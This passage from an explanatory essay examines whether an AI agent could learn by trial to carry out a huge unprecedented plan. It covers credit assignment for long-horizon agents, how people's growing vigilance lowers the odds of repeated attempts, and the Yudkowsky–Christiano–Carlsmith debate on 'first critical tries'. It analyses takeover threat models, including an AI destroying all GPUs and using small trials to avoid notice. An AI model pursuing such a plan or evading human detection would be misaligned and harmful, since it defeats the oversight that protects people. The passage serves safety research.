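Carlini's agents got stuck when they lacked feedback on partial progress. Separate tests had shown them which parts of the compiler worked, but building the Linux kernel was one giant task, so all 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it, and then overwrote each other's changes. Carlini got them working again by compiling most of the files with GCC and only a random selection with the new compiler. If the result failed, the fault had to involve that selection, so agents could narrow it down and work on different bugs at once. This solution needed an existing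 compiler that was known to work, and an unprecedented plan has no working version to compare against.

Training a model on its own attempts runs into the same difficulty, because a reward at the end of a run doesn't show which actions led to it. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) treats this as a fundamental bottleneck. In the example with the shops, the agent might send 300 messages before it learns whether the supplier will lower its prices, and even a complete record of them wouldn't show which ones mattered.

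Researchers have proposed several ways to get more information out of a late reward:

- A reverse curriculum starts the agent close to the goal and gradually moves the starting point back. Some recent versions rely on a reference solution, which an unprecedented plan doesn't have.
- The method in *Depth Before Breadth* (2026) estimates how often the model succeeds from various points along a run, and gives credit to early actions that lead to promising ones. To do this, it has to continue from the same point many times, and a real negotiation can't be rewound.
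- *Retrospective In-Context Learning for Temporal Credit Assignment with Large Language Models* (2026) compares how likely the model is to choose each action before and after feedback enters its context. If an action's probability rises from 0.2 to 0.4, the method treats it as a good choice.

The last of these seems best suited to a plan that the agent can attempt only a few times. But this approach relies on the model to judge in hindsight which actions were good, and the experiments on reflection showed that models often misdiagnose their own failures.

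### Failures that alert others

A second obstacle is that people also learn from the agent's trials. Yudkowsky's example of a huge act is destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips that run AI systems. In the MIRI essay, he argues that an AI couldn't practise this over a thousand failed tries "because people will notice". Even an agent with a perfect record of its failures would then face people who were on guard.

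In the ladder, an alarm is all or nothing, but people can also grow more careful gradually. Suppose the agent's chance of success on a step starts at 0.3 and halves after each failure, to 0.15, then 0.075. Its chance of succeeding within five tries is about 0.48, compared with 0.83 if nobody reacts. Most of that 0.48 comes from the first two tries.

Small trials reduce this problem, since a supplier is less likely to notice a failed deal between two shops than one between 200. But an agent that forgets its last failure loses some of this benefit, because it may make the same offer the next day to a supplier that has become suspicious, instead of waiting or changing its approach.

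### A last step unlike the others

The third obstacle is that the final step may differ from everything the agent has practised. A supplier might ignore a group of ten shops, or even 200, but cut off a group large enough to threaten its profits. The smaller trials would then have taught the agent how to persuade shops, but not how to withstand retaliation from the supplier.

In the ladder with costly failures, suppose that the agent's lessons don't apply to the fifth step, and that it gets only one try at it. Its chance on that step is 0.3, and its chance of finishing falls from 0.39 to

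0.6443 × 0.8794³ × 0.3 ≈ 0.13

Yudkowsky makes a similar argument about building safe AI. Developers can experiment on weak systems and survive their mistakes. But on what he calls the first critical try, when they first run a system able to kill everyone, the system has to be safe already, because a bad enough failure would leave nobody to learn from it. Whatever they learned on weaker systems has to carry over to a stronger one that they have never tested under those conditions.

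Yudkowsky returned to the argument in May 2026, in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (ASI is artificial superintelligence). One of his examples is the Mars Observer, a space probe that NASA launched in 1992. NASA had experience from earlier probes, understood the physics and could run tests on the ground, but those tests could not reproduce eleven months in zero gravity. It lost contact with the probe three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars, most likely because fuel vapours had leaked past a valve, built up over those months and exploded when the engine restarted.

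Another of his examples involves an opponent. Lending someone ten dollars doesn't show whether they can be trusted with a billion, because they can tell the difference and may wait for the larger sum. The supplier in the example with the shops could likewise tolerate small groups until a large one appears.

Christiano accepts that there will be a first critical try, but he thinks researchers can learn a lot beforehand from experiments and failures with weaker systems. He says Yudkowsky often conflates the claim that the first critical try must succeed with the claim that researchers can't learn from earlier ones. He also sees no need for a sudden leap from weak systems to strong ones, since developers can keep training a system as its abilities gradually grow.

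Carlsmith (2024), in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, adds that a critical try isn't necessarily dangerous. The first sip from a new bottle of water is critical because the water might contain a deadly poison, but it almost never does. People also sometimes get hard things right the first time. His example is the moon landing, which engineers prepared for with similar enough practice at lower stakes. He thinks the real worry is that AI may not allow enough practice of that kind.

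In his 2026 post, Yudkowsky grants that earlier tries teach something, and that the Mars Observer would have failed sooner without them, but he argues that they don't teach enough. In the discussion below the post, the researcher Sam Marks replied that work on weaker systems can substantially change the odds of a catastrophe, and that the remaining dispute is about how much. The post's historical examples show that careful preparation sometimes fails, and the moon landing shows that it sometimes succeeds, but these cases can't settle the dispute because they don't measure how much carries over from one AI system to the next.

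The same uncertainty applies to an agent working its way up to a plan of its own. In the transfer tests described earlier, experience helped agents start related tasks faster but seldom improved their final results. None of those tests ended with an opponent reacting to the size of the plan, so they provide little evidence about the hardest case.

Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagree about how an AI system would become able to carry out a huge, unprecedented project, but neither account requires a deployed agent to remember its earlier attempts. Yudkowsky thinks the system would have to apply its abilities far outside the conditions it trained in. Christiano expects it to combine skills from many smaller tasks, and expects people to see slightly less impressive systems first. On either view, a lack of memory between episodes is weak protection if the system already has the skill when it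 starts.
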